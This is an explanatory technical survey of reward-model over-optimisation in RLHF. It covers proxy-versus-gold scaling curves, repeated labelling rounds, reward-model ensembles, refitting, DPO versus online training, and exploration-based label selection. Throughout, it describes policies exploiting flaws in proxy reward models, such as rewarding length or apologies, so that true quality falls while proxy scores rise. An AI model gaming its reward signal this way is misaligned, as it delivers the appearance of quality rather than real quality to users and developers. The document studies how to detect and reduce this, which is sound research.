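Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a gold reward model, meaning that they treated its scores as the truth. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers from a policy and labelthe answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels from the gold model, as an ordinary reward model is trained on labels from people. While training a policy against a frozen proxy, the researchers could check the gold score of its outputs at any point.

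The simulation reproduces only one way RLHF goes wrong. A proxy fitted to limited data is an imperfect copy of its labeller, and training exploits the differences. People's choices can also differ from what they really want, as when they pick an answer that only looks correct. The simulation leaves this problem out because the gold model's choices match its own scores by definition, and Gao and colleagues consider this its main limitation. The gold model and the proxies also came from the GPT-3 family, which may make the gold model easier for a proxy to imitate than people are.

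The gold model's labels were also always consistent, while human labellers often disagree. Developers therefore can't apply a label count or a safe distance from these experiments to human labellers. The general pattern is more trustworthy, because OpenAI had already found it with human labellers in 2020.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set that policy's gold score to zero. With best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed

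R(d) = d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β how quickly it diminishes. The researchers fitted both to the data separately for each method. They chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run up to N = 60,000, or 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

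The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.15 for best-of-N (both values are invented). The gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. The peak height is 0.6 standard deviations of gold scores. The gain is gone by d = 4, or 16 nats, but getting there would take 24 million answers per prompt.

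In reinforcement learning, if α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 0.74 when d = 7.4 (55 nats) and has disappeared by 403 nats. A policy can reach that distance just by training for longer. The proxy's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would not see the decline.

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, both are normally distributed, and the error has half the variance of the gold score. Outputs whose proxy score is three points above average have a gold score that is, on average, only two points above average. A third of the apparent gain is error, but this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises.

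Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the labelled data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the labelled pairs, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, the top answer by proxy score described a tornado as a swirling cloud of air, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

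### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. With reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the example above, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises its height from 0.74 to 1.25.

More labels also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training once on 8,000 different ones did.

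A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far but did not raise the gold score at any given distance, so stopping training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

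Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for label count. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-N sampling could reach grew as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A plain log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, but the square root was clearly better for the two larger ones.

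The gain grows very slowly with the number of labels, M. In the idealised model behind the formula, each answer's quality is a random draw from a bell curve, and labels help a policy find the best draws. The best of a thousand draws is only a little better than the best of a hundred. If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, squaring M from 600 to 360,000 raises the gain by only 41%.

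All of these labels were for outputs of one fixed starting model, so the formula describes single-batch collection. It doesn't estimate how useful the same labels would be on a later policy's outputs. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted stored answers instead of training a policy, and they have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

### A prediction for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate what fresh labels would add. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a newly fitted reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

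R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term is the benefit of working in rounds. In the example, a single round covering a distance of 7.4 yields 0.74, two rounds covering the same distance yield 1.25, and four yield 1.76. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each additional round adds less than the one before. Adding rounds reduces only the loss described by β, so the losses from ordinary noise remain.

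Gao and colleagues did not run repeated rounds. They expected the formula to fail when rounds became very short, and they left it to others to check whether α and β stay the same.

### Four rounds with simulated labels

Wolf and colleagues did run repeated rounds, using instructions from AlpacaFarm, a set of tools and data for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preferences. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran four rounds and repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

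The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001, compared with 0.05 in OpenAI's main summarisation runs. Policies could therefore move hundreds of nats, far enough to expose a bad reward model. In the first round, the gold score rose, then collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. The zero point is a convention, so the size of the drop matters more than the sign. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores at those distances.

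The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round, but for most methods the gains were small after the third. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every setting. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full spreads of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors on the highest-scoring outputs. After an initial improvement, the two spreads moved apart again at large distances in every round, and fastest in the first.

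### More labels or better-placed labels

A new round gives the reward model more labels, and the new labels are on outputs closer to what the policy now writes. Wolf and colleagues combined the labels from different rounds in three ways, which helps to separate these two effects. The table compares the three methods with the first round. In each case, the policy restarted from the supervised model.

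| Labels behind the reward model | Number | Policies that wrote the answers | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | Supervised model | Collapsed beyond about 200 nats |
| Fourth round, latest labels only | 1,000 | Third-round policy | Much better, no collapse |
| Fourth round, sample from all rounds | 1,000 | All so far | Slightly better again |
| Fourth round, all labels pooled | 4,000 | All so far | Best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |

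The first two rows have the same number of labels, so the improvement is good evidence that the placement of labels matters, although the second row is the one setting with only four seeds. The last two rows draw on the same mixture of rounds, but one has four times as many labels as the other. Comparing them suggests that the number of labels matters too, but this comparison is less well controlled because the settings had already produced different policies in the earlier rounds.

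The experiment lacks a run with all 4,000 labels on the supervised model's outputs, so it can't show whether four rounds are better than a single batch of the same total size. The rounds were also very small. Gao and colleagues' proxies had learned almost nothing from 1,000 comparisons. The reward models in this experiment clearly learned something, but extra labels probably helped them more than they would have helped a reward model that already had 50,000. Anthropic's controlled experiment in 2022 kept the total number of labels fixed and found that a mixture including later policies' outputs worked better. Google DeepMind's comparison of schedules in 2026 tested the question on a larger scale.

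Pooling old and new labels may also be easier with a simulated labeller, because its standards never change. When people do the labelling, their standards can shift, so new labels can contradict old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute the compatibility of their batches to annotation guidelines that stayed nearly constant.

### Where each round's policy starts

Wolf and colleagues also compared three ways of starting the policy in each round: returning to the supervised model, continuing from the previous round's final policy, or moving the starting weights only part of the way towards that policy.

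Returning to the supervised model was safest. It discards the previous round's policy training, but the labels carry over, and so do their benefits.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked worst. These policies over-optimised again in the second round, and in the third and fourth their average gold score never rose above zero. Policies trained on the same sampled labels but restarted from the supervised model improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's outputs becoming less varied over such long training. A better reward model can do little to improve a policy that keeps producing similar answers.

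Moving part of the way steadily improved results on average, especially with the larger reward model, but it did not fix the runs that had over-optimised most.

The formula for repeated rounds assumes that each round continues from the last policy, which was the worst choice here. But it also assumes that each round covers a modest distance, and these rounds ran well past the point where the gold score began to fall. Continuing from the last policy might work much better if each round stopped near the gold score's peak. Developers with human labellers can't see the gold score, so they would have to guess where that peak is.

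### Several reward models instead of one

Some methods try to repair the reward without collecting new labels. One is to fit several reward models and trust their scores less on outputs where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fitted five reward models to the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

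They tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models. Suppose the five models score one output at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all score another output at 1.2. The first output has the higher mean, 1.4, because of one very high score that is probably a mistake. Its lowest score is only 0.9, and subtracting half the variance reduces its mean to 1.08, so both cautious rules rank the second output higher.

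Coste and colleagues made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-N sampling, ensembles then raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model, compared with about 30% when the labels were clean. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, but the two cautious rules did not, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which also limited how much the policy improved.

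The five models shared the same pretrained network and the same labels, so they probably shared many errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs. Even then, all members had some errors in common, and combining their scores did not stop policies from exploiting those errors.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this limit mathematically. If the reward models are unbiased, the shortfall in gold reward shrinks with the square root of their number, so using four times as many models roughly halves it. Adding models does not reduce a bias that all of them share.

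Using models from different families does not guarantee different errors, either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgment of four language models from different developers, one of which was the policy itself. The policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average judgment kept improving. This test used only the mean, so a more cautious rule for combining the judgments might have delayed the decline.

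Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds, which had been trained on outputs from different policies. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores was no better than using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, taking either the mean or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both methods did almost as well as pooling all the labels.

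But using an ensemble means running every reward model on every output the policy produces. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also discusses averaging the models' weights into a single network, which takes less compute. Wolf and colleagues tried this too, and it performed about as well as the ensemble of small models. Pooling the labels only makes the reward model take longer to fit, so it is the better choice when developers still have the old comparisons.

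### Refitting on old labels

Ensembles leave the reward models frozen, but Ackermann and colleagues refitted their reward model during policy training, giving more weight to old comparisons between answers that the current policy is still likely to write. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label about 278,000 pairs and refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. The table shows how often the gold model scored the final policy's answers above the reference answers.

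| Task and policy | Frozen reward model | Two refits |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds and the others come from single runs. The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Two refits lengthened the whole procedure by only 19%. With GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57% to 70%.

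It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001 to keep extreme weights from dominating the fit. A comparison with a weight of a million then counted only 1.4% more than one with a weight of 1, so most comparisons counted almost equally.

The method also changes the KL penalty. After each refit, it penalises distance from the current policy instead of the starting model, which gives the policy room to move further. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change alone, with the reward model frozen, in a single run with the smallest policy. The win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. Moving the reference point therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the full method's gain in that run. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, but not as much as the full method.

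The remaining four points could come from the weights, from chance, or from refitting itself. A newly fitted reward model may not share all the accidental errors that the policy has learned to exploit, even if it was trained on the same labels. A refit with exactly equal weights would have tested this, but the published comparisons don't include one.

Policies did better with a refit every 100,000 samples than with one every 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because they reset the value function at each refit, and it then takes a while to become accurate again. Developers who refit on new human labels would face the same problem if they also reset the value function each time.

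Other methods use information from the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy's internal activations helped distinguish responses that exploited this flaw from normal ones, so the method feeds those activations into the reward model. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model sorts the policy's new outputs into good and bad examples, drops the ambiguous ones and learns from the rest.

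A system that makes its own labels can reinforce its own faults, as one of Ackermann and colleagues' baselines illustrates. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and another model groups them by meaning. The reward model then learns from pairs in which an answer from the largest group counts as preferred to one from any other group. If most of the answers share a fault, this labelling rewards it. In three of four tests, the resulting policies did worse than those trained against an ordinary frozen reward model.

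## Training on fixed comparisons without a reward model

Ensembles and refits are meant to make the reward model more reliable, but developers can also train without one by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which was used in training Llama 3 and Olmo 3. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to PPO that requires less computation.

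### From the penalised reward to a loss on answer pairs

DPO starts from the known form of the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty, with its scaling factor written out:

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt x add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

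r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, which researchers call its implicit reward. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the ordinary reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / ρ(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / ρ(rejected)])

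where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

In the example of the two flea summaries, suppose the labeller chose B and β is 0.1. Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability of choosing B is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the policy three times as likely to write B and half as likely to write A, the probability rises to 0.54 and the loss falls to 0.61. For the probability to reach 0.62, training would have to raise the policy's odds of writing B over A by a factor of about 150.

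Each training step gives the most weight to the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO's loss depends only on the two stored answers in each comparison. The policy writes nothing during training, so it gets no feedback on what it would now write. If it becomes likely to write a Summary C that recommends the wrong drug, DPO can't penalise C directly unless C is among the stored answers. A frozen reward model trained on the same fixed batch of human judgments would give C a score, though perhaps an inaccurate one.

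In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising Reddit posts and answering single questions. Later comparisons were less favourable to DPO. In one from 2026, Google DeepMind found that methods without a reward model were uncompetitive.

### What on-policy samples contributed in 2024

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline methods using policies with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. The data came from OpenAI's summarisation project, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

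The offline and online methods both used IPO, which is closely related to DPO. The online method trained on new pairs, labelled by a 770-million-parameter preference model that had been fitted to the stored pairs. The online policies reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, though the margin was smaller on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

The researchers then tested five possible explanations.

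| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more kinds of answer | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on newly labelled pairs from a finished online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies are poor at telling good answers from bad | Compare their accuracy on stored pairs with the quality of their own answers | Little correlation |
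| The loss, which contrasts two answers, causes the problem | Imitate the winning answer instead | Gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed only slowly |

The coverage test changed only the order of the pairs. Training on them in their original order would have reproduced the online run. A little shuffling did no harm, but more shuffling made the policy much worse. This suggests that a pair is most useful while the policy is still likely to write answers like those in it.

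In their data-quality test, Tang and colleagues trained an offline policy on newly labeled pairs of very good answers, but it improved only slightly on its starting model. Anthropic's controlled experiment in 2022 had found that comparisons of better responses helped a reward model. A policy that learns directly from the pairs seems to need answers closer to its own. Tang and colleagues got better results in another test, where at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model.

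Offline training also made the winning answers less probable, but it still reduced the loss because it lowered the probability of the losing answers even more. Since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, some probability moved to answers outside the dataset, which nobody had compared.

These tests rule out simple versions of the five explanations, but coverage probably still matters. When the policy was trained to imitate winning answers, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. Larger policies also benefited more from the shuffled pairs on two of three datasets. Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling was essential, but noted that an offline method effectively becomes online if developers keep renewing its data.

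### New answers, but no new human labels

Developers can keep DPO's simple loss and still train on new answers if a model labels them. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled two answers from the current policy at each step and asked a larger language model, PaLM 2-L, which was better. They asked about each pair in both orders because such judges can favour an answer for its position. They then updated the policy, a version of the much smaller PaLM 2-XS, with a DPO step on the labelled pair.

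On Reddit summaries, the win rate of ordinary (offline) DPO against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. Human raters preferred the online version's summaries 64% of the time and the offline version's 8%, and rated the rest as ties. The figures were 59% and 20% on the helpfulness task, and 60% and 4% on the harmlessness task.

A run of 12,000 steps with 128 pairs per step takes about 1.5 million judgments, more than Meta collected from people for all of Llama 2. PaLM 2-L makes all of these judgments, so human preferences enter only through its earlier training and the instructions in its prompt. Those instructions can have a large effect. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer short answers, the policy's average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and its answers were still better than the starting model's.

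However, the online policy learned from new answers judged by a strong model, while ordinary DPO used stored answers and human choices. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the stronger judge. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) raises a similar concern about open-source models, whose gains from AI feedback may come from using a judge more capable than the model that wrote their example answers.

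In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a reward model as the judge. They fitted it to a mixture of public preference datasets and kept it fixed while they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy in three rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and the policy trained with DPO on these pairs and those from earlier rounds.

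| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| DPO in three rounds | 31.3 | 29.1 |

The procedure resembles the weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta, except that a reward model trained on old comparisons, rather than people, scored the new answers. Three rounds therefore added 60,000 pairs but no new human preferences. The reward model's slight bias toward long answers also carried over to the policy, whose answers became much longer, so Dong and colleagues also tested a length penalty.

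A more recent method gives the reward model new information during training, again without people. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 is trained to write plans for alignment experiments, with another copy of it as the reward model. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes detailed feedback on some of the plans to improve the reward model's judgments. Training directly on the stronger model's scores is the upper limit in these experiments, but the researchers consider it impractical for ordinary training.

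### Old samples and old labels

An answer can also go out of date between when the policy writes it and when the policy learns from it. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters, using Reddit summaries, a simulated labeller and a fixed reward model.

In the main test, the policy generated enough summaries for N updates and was then trained on them. With N = 1, every update used summaries from the current policy. With N = 64, the last update in each cycle used summaries from a policy 63 updates old. PPO did about equally well with N = 1 and N = 2, but its win rate fell as N grew further. Online DPO, with the reward model labelling the pairs, was the most robust to old samples and the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. Larger policies were also more robust to old samples, but using a larger reward model did not improve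 robustness.

Since a short delay did little harm, the researchers had some processors write new answers while others trained the model on the previous batch. For a chatbot based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this cut training time by 38%, and the win rate against human-written answers stayed at 57.2%. On school mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, the same method cut training time from 218 minutes to 129 without reducing accuracy. Lanchantin and colleagues' results with delayed weights are consistent with these findings.

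None of this shows that a reward model can safely rely on old human labels, because the simulated labeller's judgments in the summarisation runs were equally old at every value of N. In OpenAI's 2019 continuous system, the samples were slightly old but the human judgments were new.

### Why a reward model helps when it adds no labels

A reward model trained only on the stored comparisons can't contain more information about human preferences than they do, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any. So why should fitting a reward model and then training against it work better than training on the comparisons directly?

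*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) first made the puzzle precise by proving that, under idealised conditions, both routes lead to the same policy. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. Developers often build both from the same network, so this is a reasonable approximation.

Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and DPO loss for both. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only a fraction. Online training with the reward model also improved a policy that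 had already trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

The researchers found that several familiar explanations for the gap were incomplete. Both versions had the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a difference in the penalty couldn't explain it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the search easier. The gap also didn't depend on varied data, because online training still improved the DPO policy when all the original pairs came from one supervised model.

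Their explanation is that judging is often easier to learn than generating. In their example of a maze, a few successful routes, each preferred to routes that fail or pass through walls, can teach a reward model what counts as success. Learning a policy directly from comparisons requires evidence about which way to turn at every point. Once the reward model has learned the simple rule, reinforcement learning can find the turns with computation instead of more labels. The search is also narrower because it considers only policies that are best for some simple reward.

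If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues found that when the summaries were only two words long, online training improved the DPO policy's win rate by about one point at most. When the reward was the word overlap with a particular human-written summary, online training didn't help. To judge that overlap, a reward model must in effect contain the human summary, and a policy that contained it could output it directly.

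Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so the stored pairs may already have covered most of what the policy would write. A reward model that had learned word overlap badly would not help, whatever the reason for the usual advantage.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proved that a policy can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to write correct ones. This challenges one explanation for why a policy's implicit reward usually ranks answers less accurately than an ordinary reward model does, which is that the policy must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. A policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), or about 150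 when δ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. If the starting model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained one may still need millions.

An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. These are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, and they are easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, the implicit reward scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, even though the same policy could not write any correct routes.

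Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how the two kinds of model respond to wording. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which tends to reflect the answer's meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token, so raising the probability of one answer can lower that of another with the same meaning. In one test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, then paraphrased the answers. The ordinary reward models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. But implicit rewards did as well or better when models trained on general chat judged mathematics and code.

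This weakens part of Swamy and colleagues' case, because they cited the lower accuracy of implicit rewards as a sign that generating is harder to learn. It doesn't refute their main idea, since the policy that recognised the routes but couldn't write them clearly learned to judge more easily than to generate. Both accounts may be partly right, because a reward model that carries over to new wording is also more useful for scoring a policy's new answers.

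*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that training with a reward model can require fewer labelled comparisons than DPO. In its constructed task, only k of an answer's d features affect quality. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted to rely on only a few features can have an error of about k log d / n. If five of 1,000 features matter, the reward model needs roughly a thirtieth as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants. DPO can't exploit the small number of relevant features because its implicit reward mixes them with the rest.

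With unlimited comparisons, the better method depends on which network is too limited. If the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model can represent people's preferences, training with a reward model is at least as good as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO is at least as good. This could matter in projects like InstructGPT, where the reward model was much smaller than the largest policy.

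In Shi and colleagues' analysis, RLHF and DPO do equally well when the reward model and the policy are equally limited, but online DPO can beat both. Online DPO receives true human preferences on newly sampled answers in this analysis, unlike in the experiments with machine judges.

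## One label budget, four schedules: Google DeepMind's 2026 comparison

Most of the experiments so far changed something else along with the labelling schedule, such as the prompts, the judge or the total number of labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues ran four schedules with the same language model, prompts and labeller, and compared the policies at equal numbers of labels.

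Each policy started from a supervised version of Google's open-weight language model Gemma with about nine billion parameters. The researchers used about 200,000 training prompts and collected labels in batches of 64. They simulated human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preference data, so no people took part. They measured each policy by its win rate against the supervised model.

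### The four algorithms

Offline RLHF is single-batch collection with a frozen reward model.

Periodic RLHF is batched collection, with a new round after every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons.

In online RLHF, the reward model and the policy both change after every batch. The current policy generates a pair of responses to each of 64 prompts, the simulator picks the better response in each pair, and the reward model takes a training step on those 64 choices. The policy then takes a training step using the reward model's scores.

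Information-directed exploration follows the same loop but chooses which responses to compare. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the software sends the simulator the pair whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty.

| Algorithm | Responses that receive labels | Batches from an updated policy within the first 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy's | None |
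| Periodic | Latest policy's, renewed every 25,600 labels | None |
| Online | Current policy's | All but the first |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy's most uncertain pair out of 16 responses | All but the first |

### The affirmative nudge

The policy learns by a variation of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. In outline, each step changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ ∝ [s(y, y′) + ε] ∇ log π(y|x)

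Here y is a response to the prompt x, and y′ is another response for comparison. The signal s comes from the reward model and is positive when y looks better than y′. The last term is the direction that makes y more probable, so a positive signal makes the policy more likely to write y and a negative signal makes it less likely. The small positive constant ε is the affirmative nudge.

In the online algorithm, the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt. It learns from two pairs, the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest, and uses each pair in both orders, which makes four ordered pairs. Suppose the signal is +0.40 for the best response and −0.40 for the worst, and the nudge adds 0.05 to each (all invented values). The policy moves towards the best response with a strength of 0.45 and away from the worst with a strength of 0.35.

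Asghari and colleagues added the nudge because policies often "tank" during RLHF, and they had to stop this before they could get the gains from online learning. The nudge probably works because lowering the probability of a bad response doesn't determine where that probability goes. Some of it can go to text that the policy has never written and the reward model has never scored, much as Tang and colleagues saw probability move to answers outside their dataset. The nudge makes the upward pushes slightly stronger than the downward ones, which keeps more of the probability on text the policy already writes.

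This can't be the whole explanation, because a constant added to every signal cancels out on average when a policy learns from random samples of its own text. The nudge must therefore work through the limited number of samples in each step or the selection of the highest and lowest scores.

### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

The researchers plot win rates against the number of labels. Offline training improved as labels were added, but the other three algorithms did much better. Information-directed exploration was clearly the best, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched offline training on 200,000. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the paper in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, periodic and plain online training helped but did not match information-directed exploration.

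Asghari and colleagues deliberately chose extreme examples to illustrate the difference. In one prompt, a person who walked at 10 km/h would have gone 20 km further at 14 km/h, and the question is how far they actually walked. The offline policy set up the right equations but solved them incorrectly, got 33.33 km and answered that none of the four options was correct. The policy trained with exploration divided the extra 20 km by the extra 4 km/h to get five hours, and correctly answered 50 km.

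The headline comparison does not test periodic collection. It is made at 20,000 labels, which is less than one period, so the periodic algorithm had not yet renewed its data and was still doing the same thing as offline training. By then, the exploring algorithm had updated its reward model about 312 times. By 200,000 labels, the periodic algorithm had renewed its data seven times.

Rounds of 25,600 labels are also longer than those in some real projects. Anthropic's weekly rounds in 2022 averaged about 4,400 comparisons, roughly a sixth as many, and one of OpenAI's rounds in 2020 had 5,231. A periodic run with rounds of that size would have renewed its data three or four times within the first 20,000 labels. The experiment shows that updating every 64 labels can work very well, but it did not test intervals between 64 and 25,600 labels, where a more convenient schedule might do nearly as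 well.

### How an ensemble picks a pair

The algorithm's name goes back to Russo and Van Roy's *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2017), which studied how a decision maker should balance learning more against using what it already knows. Here the two are separate. The software chooses pairs for labelling only by how much the reward model is likely to learn from their labels, while the policy trains on the reward model's best estimate.

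The researchers attached 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model to find informative pairs of responses. In each pair of networks, one has random weights that never change and the other learns from the labels. Adding both outputs to the main score gives one ensemble member's score for a response, so the ensemble has 100 members. Training makes the members give similar scores to responses like those in the labelled data, because they are all fitted to the same choices, but the fixed random networks still make their scores differ on unfamiliar responses.

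For every pair among the 16 responses, 120 pairs in all, each member gives a probability that the first response would win. The software then selects the pair for which these probabilities vary most. An invented example with five members shows how this works:

| Pair | Members' probabilities that the first response wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.1000 |
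| C | 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.0002 |

The average is 0.5 for both A and B, but only B is worth labeling. On A, every member predicts that the responses are about equally good, so a person's choice would be close to random and would add little information. On B, some members must be badly wrong, and a label helps show which. On C, every member already predicts the clear winner.

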